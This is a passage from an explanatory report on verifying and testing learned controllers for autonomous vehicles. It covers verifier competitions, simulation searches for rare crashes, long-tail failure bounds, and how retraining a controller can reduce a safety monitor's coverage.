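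Verifiers can also contain bugs. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Competition organisers therefore include some problems with known answers. In the main track of the 2026 competition, they marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner. They want each tool to eventually output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor relying on a proof about a vehicle has good reason to ask for a checkable proof too.

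### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It settled 2,575 problems in 2025, but the organisers have since expanded the main track from 16 sets of problems to 24, so the difference does not measure progress.

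The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. Difficulty depends as much on the property being checked as on the network's size. Some problems for the largest network let only one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary.

Image classifiers show how much accuracy a proof can cost. Kaulen trained six of them with methods designed to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network. Four of the networks sort small photos into ten categories:

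| Network | Largest change to each colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | Correct on unaltered photos | Proved correct under all allowed changes | Unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

A network that can withstand larger changes gets many more ordinary photos wrong. A vehicle that recognised less than 60% of what was in front of it would be useless, no matter how good the proofs about it were.

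When each colour value can change by up to 2, the wider network has fewer proofs than the standard one, but it is not necessarily less robust. If every unfinished check had succeeded, the wider network would have reached 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%, so choosing the one with more proofs could mean choosing the worse network.

AI has made verifiers easier to build. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. Building a competitive verifier may no longer take a specialist team years, although the same mathematical limits still apply to the proofs.

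Networks verified in a closed loop are still much smaller. The 2026 exercise that Sasaki and colleagues describe used 12 problems, and no controller had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. In the problem most relevant to driving, one car follows another, starting 79 to 100 metres behind at about 30 metres per second, and the car in front suddenly brakes. All four tools proved, in under four seconds each, that the follower keeps a safe distance (about 52 metres at its starting speed) for the next five seconds.

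This proof about a learned controller covers every starting position and speed in the stated ranges. But the network receives the distance and speeds as exact numbers, so the proof does not show that a camera would recognise the car. It also does not cover pedestrians, wet roads or anything after the first five seconds.

The tools' results differed more on slightly harder problems. In one, a simulated drone has to reach a set height and stay there. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each of six starting ranges a hundredfold, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

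The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In a problem where a robot steers around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole ranges of states instead of single points. A developer who wants proofs should therefore plan for them before training.

### What a partial proof can provide

A proof that covers only some conditions can still rule out a serious failure under those conditions. Sasaki and colleagues include a simplified collision-avoidance system in which one aircraft descends towards another about 130 feet below. Networks advise the pilot whether to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked four descent rates under two assumptions about how the pilot follows the advice.

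| Descent rate (feet per second) | Pilot picks the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

An engineer could use this table to restrict when the system operates, to retrain the networks for faster descents, or to require pilots to respond in a certain way. A single verdict of "unsafe" would have been less useful. The proofs apply only to the four rates checked, so the engineer would still need another proof for the rates in between.

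The delivery vehicle's maker could use the same approach. If type B errors happen when the vehicle takes corners too fast, a proof that it always slows down on corners would rule out those errors within its mapped area, as long as the map and the model are right. The proof would not show how the safety monitor copes with the remaining errors. "Checking whether a fix made the whole system safer" covers that question.

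When engineers cannot rule out a failure, they may be able to limit how far a controller can stray. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) trained networks to steer a simulated rectangular robot through two rooms joined by a corridor. The networks first learned from 500 example routes, but this training offered little protection in places the routes did not cover.

The researchers then divided the robot's possible positions and orientations into boxes. For each box, they used interval bounds to find every command the network might give, and a model of the robot to find every position it might occupy one step later. They added a penalty to the training wherever these positions overlapped a wall. They repeated this for 50 rounds, subdividing boxes mainly where the predicted overlap was too large. The most finely divided case took 6,990 boxes, about half as many as a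 uniform grid would have needed.

For three networks, the volume of possible next states outside the safe area fell by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9%. But the networks also followed the example routes less closely, and their original training loss rose by 6–7%.

These figures are reductions in a worst-case bound, so collisions may not have fallen by the same percentages. Part of the improvement could come from networks that are easier to bound. The volume also does not reflect how often the robot visits each place, so a small unsafe area in the middle of the corridor could matter more than a large one in an unused corner. The bound covers only one step at a time and assumes an accurate model of the robot. Even so, the bound shows engineers where collisions remain possible, including places where no test has found one. They could then slow the robot down there or keep it away.

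### Should developers aim for strong guarantees?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious programme in which developers of powerful AI systems would build three components. A world model would describe how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a certificate, which others could check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate could give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

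Their case rests largely on the weakness of testing, which covers only a few situations when a system may behave differently in others. That may be tolerable when each failure does limited harm and engineers can learn from it, but not when one failure could be catastrophic. To prove a guarantee, developers must also state their assumptions. If the delivery vehicle's guarantee assumes that its brakes can slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second, engineers can measure its braking each morning and keep it off the road if it falls short.

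A year earlier, Bensalem and colleagues were much less optimistic, arguing that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for realistic learned systems. Formal methods already struggle with conventional programs of several thousand lines, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Some desirable properties also conflict, as accuracy and robustness do in Kaulen's image classifiers. They add that failures in learned models are so easy to find that hoping for a perfect model seems unrealistic. They recommend improving a network through testing and verification, then proving a statistical limit on how often it fails and working out what that limit implies for the whole system.

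The two positions overlap, since Dalrymple and colleagues also accept bounds on probability. They differ more on whether anyone can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, while many of the most worrying dangers from AI involve physical and social processes that nobody can model or measure in enough detail. He also doubts that AI will help to build such models in time.

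Vibecheck shows that AI can already help with one of the three parts, the verifier. That weakens objections based on how much work proofs take, but a better verifier cannot define a pedestrian or predict what a child on the kerb will do next. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for systems that act freely among people and weakest for components with a narrow task and well-understood physics.

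A vehicle contains both kinds of component. The delivery company could reasonably try to prove that its vehicle keeps to the speed limit and brakes in time once it has located an obstacle. Neither proof requires defining a pedestrian. But if most of the vehicle's 20 remaining errors per million trips begin with a failure to detect an obstacle, even braking that was proved correct would prevent few of them.

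## Finding the worst failures and estimating what is left

To find failures they cannot rule out by proof, engineers think through what could go wrong, search for crashes in simulation and study incidents on the road. All of these methods miss some failures, so engineers also need to estimate the risk that remains after they fix what they found.

### Hazard analysis before building

Hazard analysis starts with a list of what the system has to do. For each function, engineers ask how it could fail and what would happen next. For example, the delivery vehicle has to detect people, but it might miss someone, notice them too late, or report a person who isn't there. Missing someone could cause a collision, and a false detection could trigger an emergency stop in front of a lorry. The engineers then rank the hazards and decide which ones the design must prevent.

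For ordinary cars, ISO 26262 ranks a hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm (controllability). Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, ask what controllability to assign when there is no driver. The cautious answer is to assume that nobody can step in, which raises the ranking of many hazards.

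Analysts who examine a system part by part can miss accidents in which every part works as designed. A camera system might be designed to wait for several frames before it reports a pedestrian, while a planner designed for instant reports leaves too little room to stop. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, note that some accidents come from such interactions and that context determines whether an error is dangerous. For example, mistaking a horse-drawn carriage for a truck does no harm if the car keeps a safe distance from it.

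Hazard analysis is weakest on failures caused by gaps in the training data. Koopman and Wagner observe that a learned system's requirements are largely implicit in its data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones. Nobody writes down "recognise people in yellow" as a requirement, and an analyst could have listed "fails to detect a pedestrian" as a hazard without thinking of yellow raincoats.

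### Searching for crashes in simulation

Simulation can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The simplest approach, Monte Carlo simulation, draws traffic, weather and sensor errors at random in realistic proportions and counts the crashes. It is slow when crashes are rare. After the fix for type A, the delivery vehicle makes 20 dangerous errors per million trips, so engineers would have to simulate about 50,000 trips to find each one.

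Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then adjusts the error count to compensate. Suppose type B errors, which occur 15 times per million trips, happen only on trips with a tight corner on a wet road, and one trip in 1,000 includes such a corner. Engineers would have to simulate about a million random trips to see 15 errors. If they put a wet corner in half of the simulated trips, they would need only about 2,000. Wet corners are then 500 times too common, so each error counts as 1/500 of an error. The estimate is 15 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000, or 15 per million trips.

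The correction depends on knowing how common the conditions are. If one trip in 200 included a wet corner, the true rate would be 75 per million. Engineers also have to know where to look for failures, unless they use an adaptive version of the method, which learns this from earlier runs. O'Kelly and Sinha report in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that an adaptive version estimated the probability of an accident on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation.

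Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely path to a crash. A learning program controls some disturbance, such as errors in a sensor, and its score at each moment is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a higher total means a more probable sequence of disturbances. The program loses points if a run ends without a crash, and it loses more the further apart the vehicles stayed. Over many runs, it learns to cause crashes with disturbances that are as probable as possible.

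#### A 2026 test on commercial truck software

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried AST on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The self-driving truck company Torc Robotics supported the work and employs three of the researchers. In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and AST can change only where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The researchers drew the position errors from a bell curve that widens with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road was 2 metres.

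The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). It generates many sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the generator on those, and repeats the process.

Random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which does not show that the true rate is zero (see "Testing for rare failures"). A simple driving model often used in research crashed in 40% of random runs. After 1,000 training runs each, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs, and DiFS in 3% of 300.

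Both methods pick sensor errors to cause crashes, so neither result is the truck's crash rate. Warner and colleagues found that the DiFS collisions were more varied and involved more likely sensor errors, so AST's higher percentage does not make it the better method. AST is prone to mode collapse, where the crashes it finds all follow much the same pattern. Hundreds of its crashes may therefore amount to a single failure mode.

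The researchers used the details of the crashes to separate planner faults from crashes the truck could not have avoided. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it could. In the other five it could have braked in time, which suggests the planner was at fault. The researchers also grouped the AST crashes by their pattern of sensor errors and worked out a typical sequence for each group. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried, so engineers could reuse the sequences to test a later repair.

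The study covers one family of manoeuvres and one kind of sensor error, and the researchers did not investigate whether the same crashes would happen to a real truck. *Efficient Black box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* had already described a similar search on a commercial system, using importance sampling to find and rank failures of OpenPilot, a driving system made by Comma AI.

#### What a search leaves out

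A search can vary only what its designers allow it to vary. If it varies only the error in a nearby car's position, it will not expose a problem with yellow raincoats. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes this objection to both simulators and test tracks, since they cover only situations that someone has thought of. Engineers can widen the search by mixing invalid data with normal inputs, though someone still has to think of the invalid values. In one of Koopman's examples, a robot that received an infinite joint angle began to windmill dangerously.

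### Reviewing incidents

Incidents on real roads can include circumstances that nobody put into a simulator. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a standard test in which a car approaches another that is braking. The test varies the cars' speeds but leaves out circumstances such as roadworks, which make a crash much more likely. Parashar and Fan used a language model to turn American crash reports into simulated scenarios that include such details.

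The study used only 235 of its 2,295 crash records, about a tenth. In 384 of the records, the description was redacted and unreadable. From the rest, the study kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because its simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This excluded every crash involving a reversing vehicle. Of the 235 crashes kept, 214 happened at intersections and one on a traffic circle. The language model also rewrote some crashes to suit the simulator, so a scenario may differ from the crash it is based on.

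Incident reviews tend to miss failures that are rare or do no damage. If the delivery vehicle fails to see a pedestrian who steps back just in time, there may be no report. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even when luck prevents the harm, and that companies should act the first time they see one. Koopman also argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is if engineers had waited for planes to crash before fixing problems.

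Finding a failure also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning is part of the cause, because it can be hard to work out which training data would remove an unwanted behavior.

### Why early fixes pay most

The best-known evidence on how unequal software faults are comes from IBM. In a study published in 1984, Edward Adams analysed the design errors that customers reported in the company's software from 1975 to 1980. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, summarise his data for nine major products and group the faults by how long one fault would take, on average, to cause a failure for one user.

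| Average time for one fault to cause a failure (years of use) | Share of all fixes | Share of failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Faults in the top two rows accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures, while those in the bottom two rows accounted for 1.4% and 53.7%. A developer could therefore fix more than 98% of the faults and still leave over half of the failures.

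Rarely triggered faults can make up a large share of a system's faults but a small share of its failures. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) notes that a third of Adams's reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months, or 5,000 years. According to the table, that third of the faults caused less than 1% of the failures. Ladkin's conclusion that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures therefore confuses the two shares.

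Testing software the way people normally use it tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so engineers don't have to know in advance which faults those are. Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's data that fixing a fault found this way adds about 21 times as much to the average time between failures as fixing one found by testing every path through the program.

The IBM figures are a limited guide to safety because they count failures regardless of the harm each one did and include only faults that some customer had already run into. Rare faults also matter more in a large fleet. A fault that would affect one vehicle once in 5,000 years would affect a fleet of 10,000 about twice a year.

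Other software shows a similar pattern. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran programs repeatedly on independent inputs and found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely. As they corrected errors, the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost in a straight line, which means that each correction removed roughly the same percentage of the remaining rate. If each correction halved the rate, the first three corrections to a program with 80 failures per million runs would remove 40, 20 and 10 failures per million.

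Each fix can reduce risk far less once the most frequent failures are gone. In a hypothetical vehicle with many more rare failure modes than the delivery vehicle, ten modes each occur once in 10,000 trips, and another 100,000 each occur once in a billion trips. Every failure does the same harm. The ten frequent modes cause 1,000 failures per million trips and the rare ones cause 100, so fixing the ten cuts the total from 1,100 to 100, or by about 91%. Each later fix removes a hundred-thousandth of the risk left after those ten, so halving that risk would take 50,000 more fixes.

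### The long-tail ceiling

Further testing and repair would barely improve this vehicle. In the next million trips, engineers would see about 100 failures, nearly all of them from different failure modes. Repairing every one would lower the failure rate from 100 per million trips to 99.9.

Koopman made this argument about self-driving cars in 2018 by comparing two possible worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developer drives a billion test miles.

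| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| What testing reveals | Every kind, about ten times | About 1% of the kinds |
| Result of fixing what testing reveals | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise every 1.01 million miles |

The developer would record about 1,000 surprises in either case and might do the same amount of repair work. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concludes that a long tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Vehicles would also have to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe while dealing with them.

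This argument describes what would happen if the tail were long, but Koopman did not measure how long the tail is in driving. It also assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise, whereas retraining a learned controller might remove many. Suppose the invented vehicle's 100,000 rare modes belong to 100 families of 1,000, such as pedestrians in unusual clothing, and that training on one member of a family fixes them all. Each family would then cause one failure per million trips. A million test trips would reveal about 63 families, and fixing those would cut the failure rate from 100 to about 37 per million trips.

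Koopman agrees that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situations will help. The school-bus example is a reason for caution, because retraining apparently failed to fix even that known problem. Developers can check whether a repair generalises by leaving some situations in a class out of the training data and testing the retrained vehicle on them.

Engineers can also use a log of failures to estimate roughly how often failures they haven't yet seen will occur. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of failure modes that occurred exactly once before anyone repaired them, divided by the number of trips. If most modes have occurred only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen, but if nearly all have recurred, few are likely to be missing. With 100,000 separate modes, the invented vehicle would have about 100 one-off failures in a million trips, so the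 estimate would be 100 failures per million trips still to come. With 100 families, about 37 would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 37 per million. Both estimates match the rates that would remain after repair. The method's weak point is that someone has to judge whether two incidents are the same failure mode.

If developers cannot remove the tail of rare failures before release, somebody has to handle those failures on the road. Robotaxi companies use remote assistants for this, and Koopman doubts that robotaxis are currently viable for general use without them. For this to work, the vehicle has to recognise that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid making a mistake of their own. Recognising the need for help is especially hard because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.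 For example, if a vehicle mistakes a person in a yellow raincoat for a road sign, nothing triggers a request for help.

### A worst-case limit on what is left

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives an upper limit on the failure rate that remains after a period of testing and repair. The limit depends on the number of faults at the start, but not on how often each one causes a failure.

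Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of r per hour, and engineers remove it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives T hours undetected is exp(−rT). If it survives, it goes on causing failures at rate r, and if engineers have removed it, it causes none. Its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate is therefore:

r × exp(−rT)

A frequent fault contributes little because engineers have almost certainly found it. A very rare fault contributes little because it hardly ever causes a failure. The worst faults are in between, as the figures for a million hours of testing show:

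| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance it is still there | Expected contribution (failures per billion hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1 million hours | 36.8% | 368 |
| 10 million hours | 90.5% | 90 |
| 100 million hours | 99.0% | 10 |

To find the exact maximum, set the derivative with respect to r, which is exp(−rT) × (1 − rT), equal to zero. This gives r = 1/T, and substituting it back gives a contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, so for N faults:

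expected remaining failure rate ≤ N/(eT)

With 100 faults and a million hours of testing, the limit is 100 ÷ 2,718,000, or about 0.000037 failures per hour, which is roughly one failure every 27,000 hours. This limit is an average over all the ways testing could have turned out, so a particular system may do worse.

Most systems should do better than the limit, which is reached only if every fault has the worst possible failure rate for the time tested. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across five orders of magnitude, the limit is too pessimistic by a factor of about four. They also compared it with real failure records. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum the limit implied, and a fault introduced by a repair caused the worst exception. Telephone exchange software sometimes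 ran more than ten times longer between failures than the minimum, but did worse when new installations brought new patterns of use.

The limit's usefulness depends on the estimate of N. With 100,000 faults instead of 100, the limit is one failure every 27 hours, which is too weak to help a developer. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and repair would not change the failure rate. Koopman's ceiling is a less extreme version of the same result.

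#### Why retraining strains the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the faults are separate, so that removing one leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. It also assumes that people keep using the system in the same way, and that engineers correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure.

Bishop and Bloomfield show that a similar limit can hold under some departures from these assumptions. If a bad repair creates a new fault, only testing after that repair can reveal it, but the lost time matters less as testing hours accumulate. If each fault has to cause d failures before engineers fix it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). In the example, five failures per fault would reduce the time between failures from 27,000 hours to about 5,400.

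Retraining is a more serious departure, because it can change how often the remaining failures occur and introduce new ones ("Checking whether a fix made the whole system safer"). Suppose a company retrains its controller every 100,000 hours during a million hours of driving. If each retraining might have changed every failure rate, only the hours since the last retraining clearly count towards T. For 100 faults, the limit then rises from one failure every 27,000 hours to one every 2,700.

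The other assumptions are also doubtful. If retraining doesn't fix a failure such as passing school buses, d could be large, and nobody knows how large. The conditions of use change whenever a fleet enters a new city or operates through its first winter, and faults that could not appear before may then appear.

Even N is hard to define for a neural network. Programmers can estimate the number of defects per thousand lines of ordinary code, but there is no comparable estimate for a network. "Misses pedestrians in unusual clothing" could be one failure mode or many, depending on who writes the list and whether one repair fixes them all. The limit is therefore easier to apply to the delivery vehicle's conventional braking software than to its learned controller.

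## Checking whether a fix made the whole system safer

Suppose the delivery company has retrained its controller and type A errors no longer appear in its tests. Whether the whole vehicle is safer also depends on the rest of its driving and on its other defences.

### When improvement follows by logic

If the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed (the subset condition), and people use it exactly as before, the new system cannot fail more often, so the company doesn't need to measure the total.

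The proof is short. If p(x) is the probability of situation x, then:

P(failure) = the sum of p(x) over every situation x that ends in failure

If the system is used as before, every p(x) stays the same, so removing situations from the sum can only lower it or leave it unchanged. For the risk to fall too, each remaining failure must do no more harm than before.

A "situation" here means everything about a trip that the vehicle does not control, such as the route, the weather and what other people set out to do. It cannot mean a single moment on the road, because a retrained controller that brakes a second earlier will face different moments after that. "The system" means the vehicle with all its defences, because a controller can satisfy the condition when the whole vehicle does not.

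A programmer can sometimes show that a repair to ordinary code meets the condition, for example when the new lines run only if a sensor has failed. Retraining a network rarely allows such an argument. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft and was retrained using its known failures. The retrained network was safer overall, but on one runway the old network still did better in some conditions.

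### The delivery vehicle gets a monitor

Suppose the vehicle now has a safety monitor that prevents 95% of type A errors and 50% of all other errors from causing accidents. The figures below are per million trips.

| | Before the fix | Type A removed cleanly | Ten type A errors become type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A errors | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Type B errors | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Long-tail errors | 5 | 5 | 5 |
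| All errors | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Coverage | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Accidents | 14 | 10 | 15 |

Before the fix, type A errors cause 4 accidents (5% of 80) and the rest cause 10 (50% of 20). If the fix removes type A errors and changes nothing else, the controller makes 80% fewer errors but the vehicle has only 29% fewer accidents, because the monitor already caught most type A errors. The monitor's coverage falls from 86% to 50% even though the monitor is unchanged. The vehicle is still safer, because the fix prevents 4 accidents and adds none.

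In the last column, the retrained vehicle makes a type B error instead of the old mistake on ten trips. The controller's errors fall from 100 to 30, but accidents rise from 14 to 15. The controller meets the subset condition because it also made errors on those ten trips before retraining, but the vehicle as a whole does not, because the monitor used to prevent accidents on nearly all of those trips and now does so on only half.

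With this monitor, one type B error causes as many accidents as ten type A errors. The fix therefore makes the system less safe if it turns more than 8 of the 80 type A errors into type B errors. Without a monitor, the limit was 80.

A change in how people use the vehicle can also cancel the gain. Suppose the company removes type A errors without causing new ones, then trusts the vehicle to drive in a district with twice as many tight corners, where type B errors happen. Type B errors rise from 15 to 30 per million trips, and accidents rise to 17.5 per million. The vehicle is safer on its old routes than it was before the fix, but it has more accidents where it now drives.

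### An experiment in which the better driver crashed more

If a monitor's coverage stayed the same when a vehicle's controller was retrained, a company could measure it once, then estimate the accident rate by multiplying each new controller's error rate by the share of errors the monitor misses. Estimating those two numbers separately takes far less testing than estimating the accident rate directly. In 2022 Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this method works, having found no earlier study of the question.

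The researchers saved the neural network that drove their simulated car at five stages of its training. The emergency-braking monitor ran on conventional code and stayed the same throughout. They combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. Each of the five saved networks drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived.

The researchers then replayed each recorded drive with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise a false alarm earlier in the trip could have slowed the car enough to avoid the dangerous moment altogether. Comparing each replay with the original drive showed whether the monitor would have prevented that crash.

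The controller saved at stage 5 was a better driver than the one saved at stage 2 at every level of traffic. With the monitor, it crashed more often at every level:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone (stage 2 → stage 5) | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor | Change with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
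| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

With twice the usual number of vehicles, the later controller crashed 26% less often than the earlier one when each ran alone, but 18% more often when each ran with the monitor. The earlier controller's mistakes happened to be ones the monitor handled well. The 4% rise in crashes in normal traffic could easily be due to chance.

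Averaged over the four levels of traffic, the stage 5 car with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Assuming that coverage had stayed the same since stage 2 would have given 0.107, an underestimate of 39%. Comparing only the first and last stages would also have hidden the problem, because the stage 5 car with its monitor was safer than the stage 1 car at every level of traffic.

The simulated car was still immature at stage 5, when it crashed about once every 3.4 km in normal traffic without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. Their monitor could not cause a crash, but a real one can by braking when there is no hazard. In the two conditions with extra vehicles, the simulated monitor's false alarm rate doubled between stage 1 and stage 5. They conclude that developers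 need to reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports a milder version of the same effect in a system where a vision-language model judges whether a robot has succeeded at a task. As the robot learns, the judge misses fewer errors in total but also catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. This resembles the clean removal of type A, where coverage falls but the system still improves.

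#### Learning from the monitor

Terrosi and colleagues leave open the possibility that training a controller on its own monitor's interventions might make coverage fall further. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed this kind of training in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* as a way to repair a learned controller. Their safety controller uses a model of the vehicle to predict, several steps ahead, whether the network's next action would still leave the vehicle a way to stay safe. If not, it substitutes another action. The researchers record these corrected drives, retrain the network on them and repeat until the safety controller no longer intervenes. A refined version looks for the safe behaviour closest to what the old network would have done, so that the repair changes its driving as little as possible.

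The safety controller's interventions can teach the network to avoid only the dangers that the safety controller recognises. On the delivery vehicle, this training would supply 76 corrected type A errors per million trips and 10 corrected errors of all other kinds combined, so the network would mostly learn to avoid errors that were already harmless.

A fall in interventions is therefore weak evidence of safety. It could mean that the controller makes fewer errors or that the monitor detects fewer of them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that help to improve themselves, warns that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety. A rise in interventions doesn't necessarily mean that the system is less safe, either. In the experiments with weakened brakes in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model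 Consistency*, the updated monitor prevented collisions partly by intervening more often.

### When the other defence is a person

A monitor can also be a human, such as a safety driver or a remote supervisor. Unlike software, a person may respond differently to the same error in the same situation after a fix, because people adjust their attention to what they expect. A fix that adds no errors can therefore still lead to more accidents.

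Suppose a remote supervisor is the delivery vehicle's only other defence and initially stops 90% of errors of every type. The 100 errors per million trips then lead to 10 accidents. After a clean fix for type A, there are 20 errors, which would lead to 2 accidents if the supervisor stayed as alert as before. If the supervisor came to rely on the vehicle and stopped only 40% of errors, there would be 12 accidents. Accidents would exceed the original 10 if the supervisor stopped fewer than 50% of errors.

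The fix also gives the supervisor less practice at handling errors. If it cuts errors from 100 to 20 per million trips, a supervisor whose vehicles make a total of 200 trips a day will see an error about every 250 days instead of every 50. Someone who has to act only once or twice a year may be slower to notice the problem and less sure what to do. But a fix that eliminates needless requests for help could leave the supervisor with more attention for the necessary ones.

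The company has to measure the supervisors' new success rate because it cannot calculate it. It could stage errors in a simulator without warning, both before the fix and some months after it, and compare how many the supervisors catch and how quickly. The delay matters because supervisors come to rely on the vehicle more as they gain experience with it, and in the first week they would still expect it to behave as it did before the fix.

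Other road users may adapt as well. Pedestrians who have learned that the vehicle always stops might step out when it is closer. Its error rate on each kind of crossing would stay the same, but difficult crossings would become more common.

### A proved fix that caused other failures

A fix for one kind of failure can damage behaviour unrelated to the monitor. Adversarial training is a well-studied example. A network can misread an image after a change too small for people to see. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small changes and trains the network to give the right answer despite them.

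*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial training on a real robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. A network turned laser distance readings into one of seven movement commands. After ordinary training, the robot could follow its operator through all seven test scenarios, but the researchers found laser readings that made it drive forwards with a large object 10 cm in front of it.

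They retrained the network using interval bounds, so that they could prove it would never choose to go forwards when the readings showed an obstacle. They tried three versions of this rule, each covering more possible readings than the last:

| Rule: no forward movement if... | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| at least three neighbouring readings are under 20 cm and the others are up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
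| one reading is under 20 cm and the others are up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| one reading is under 20 cm and the others are up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

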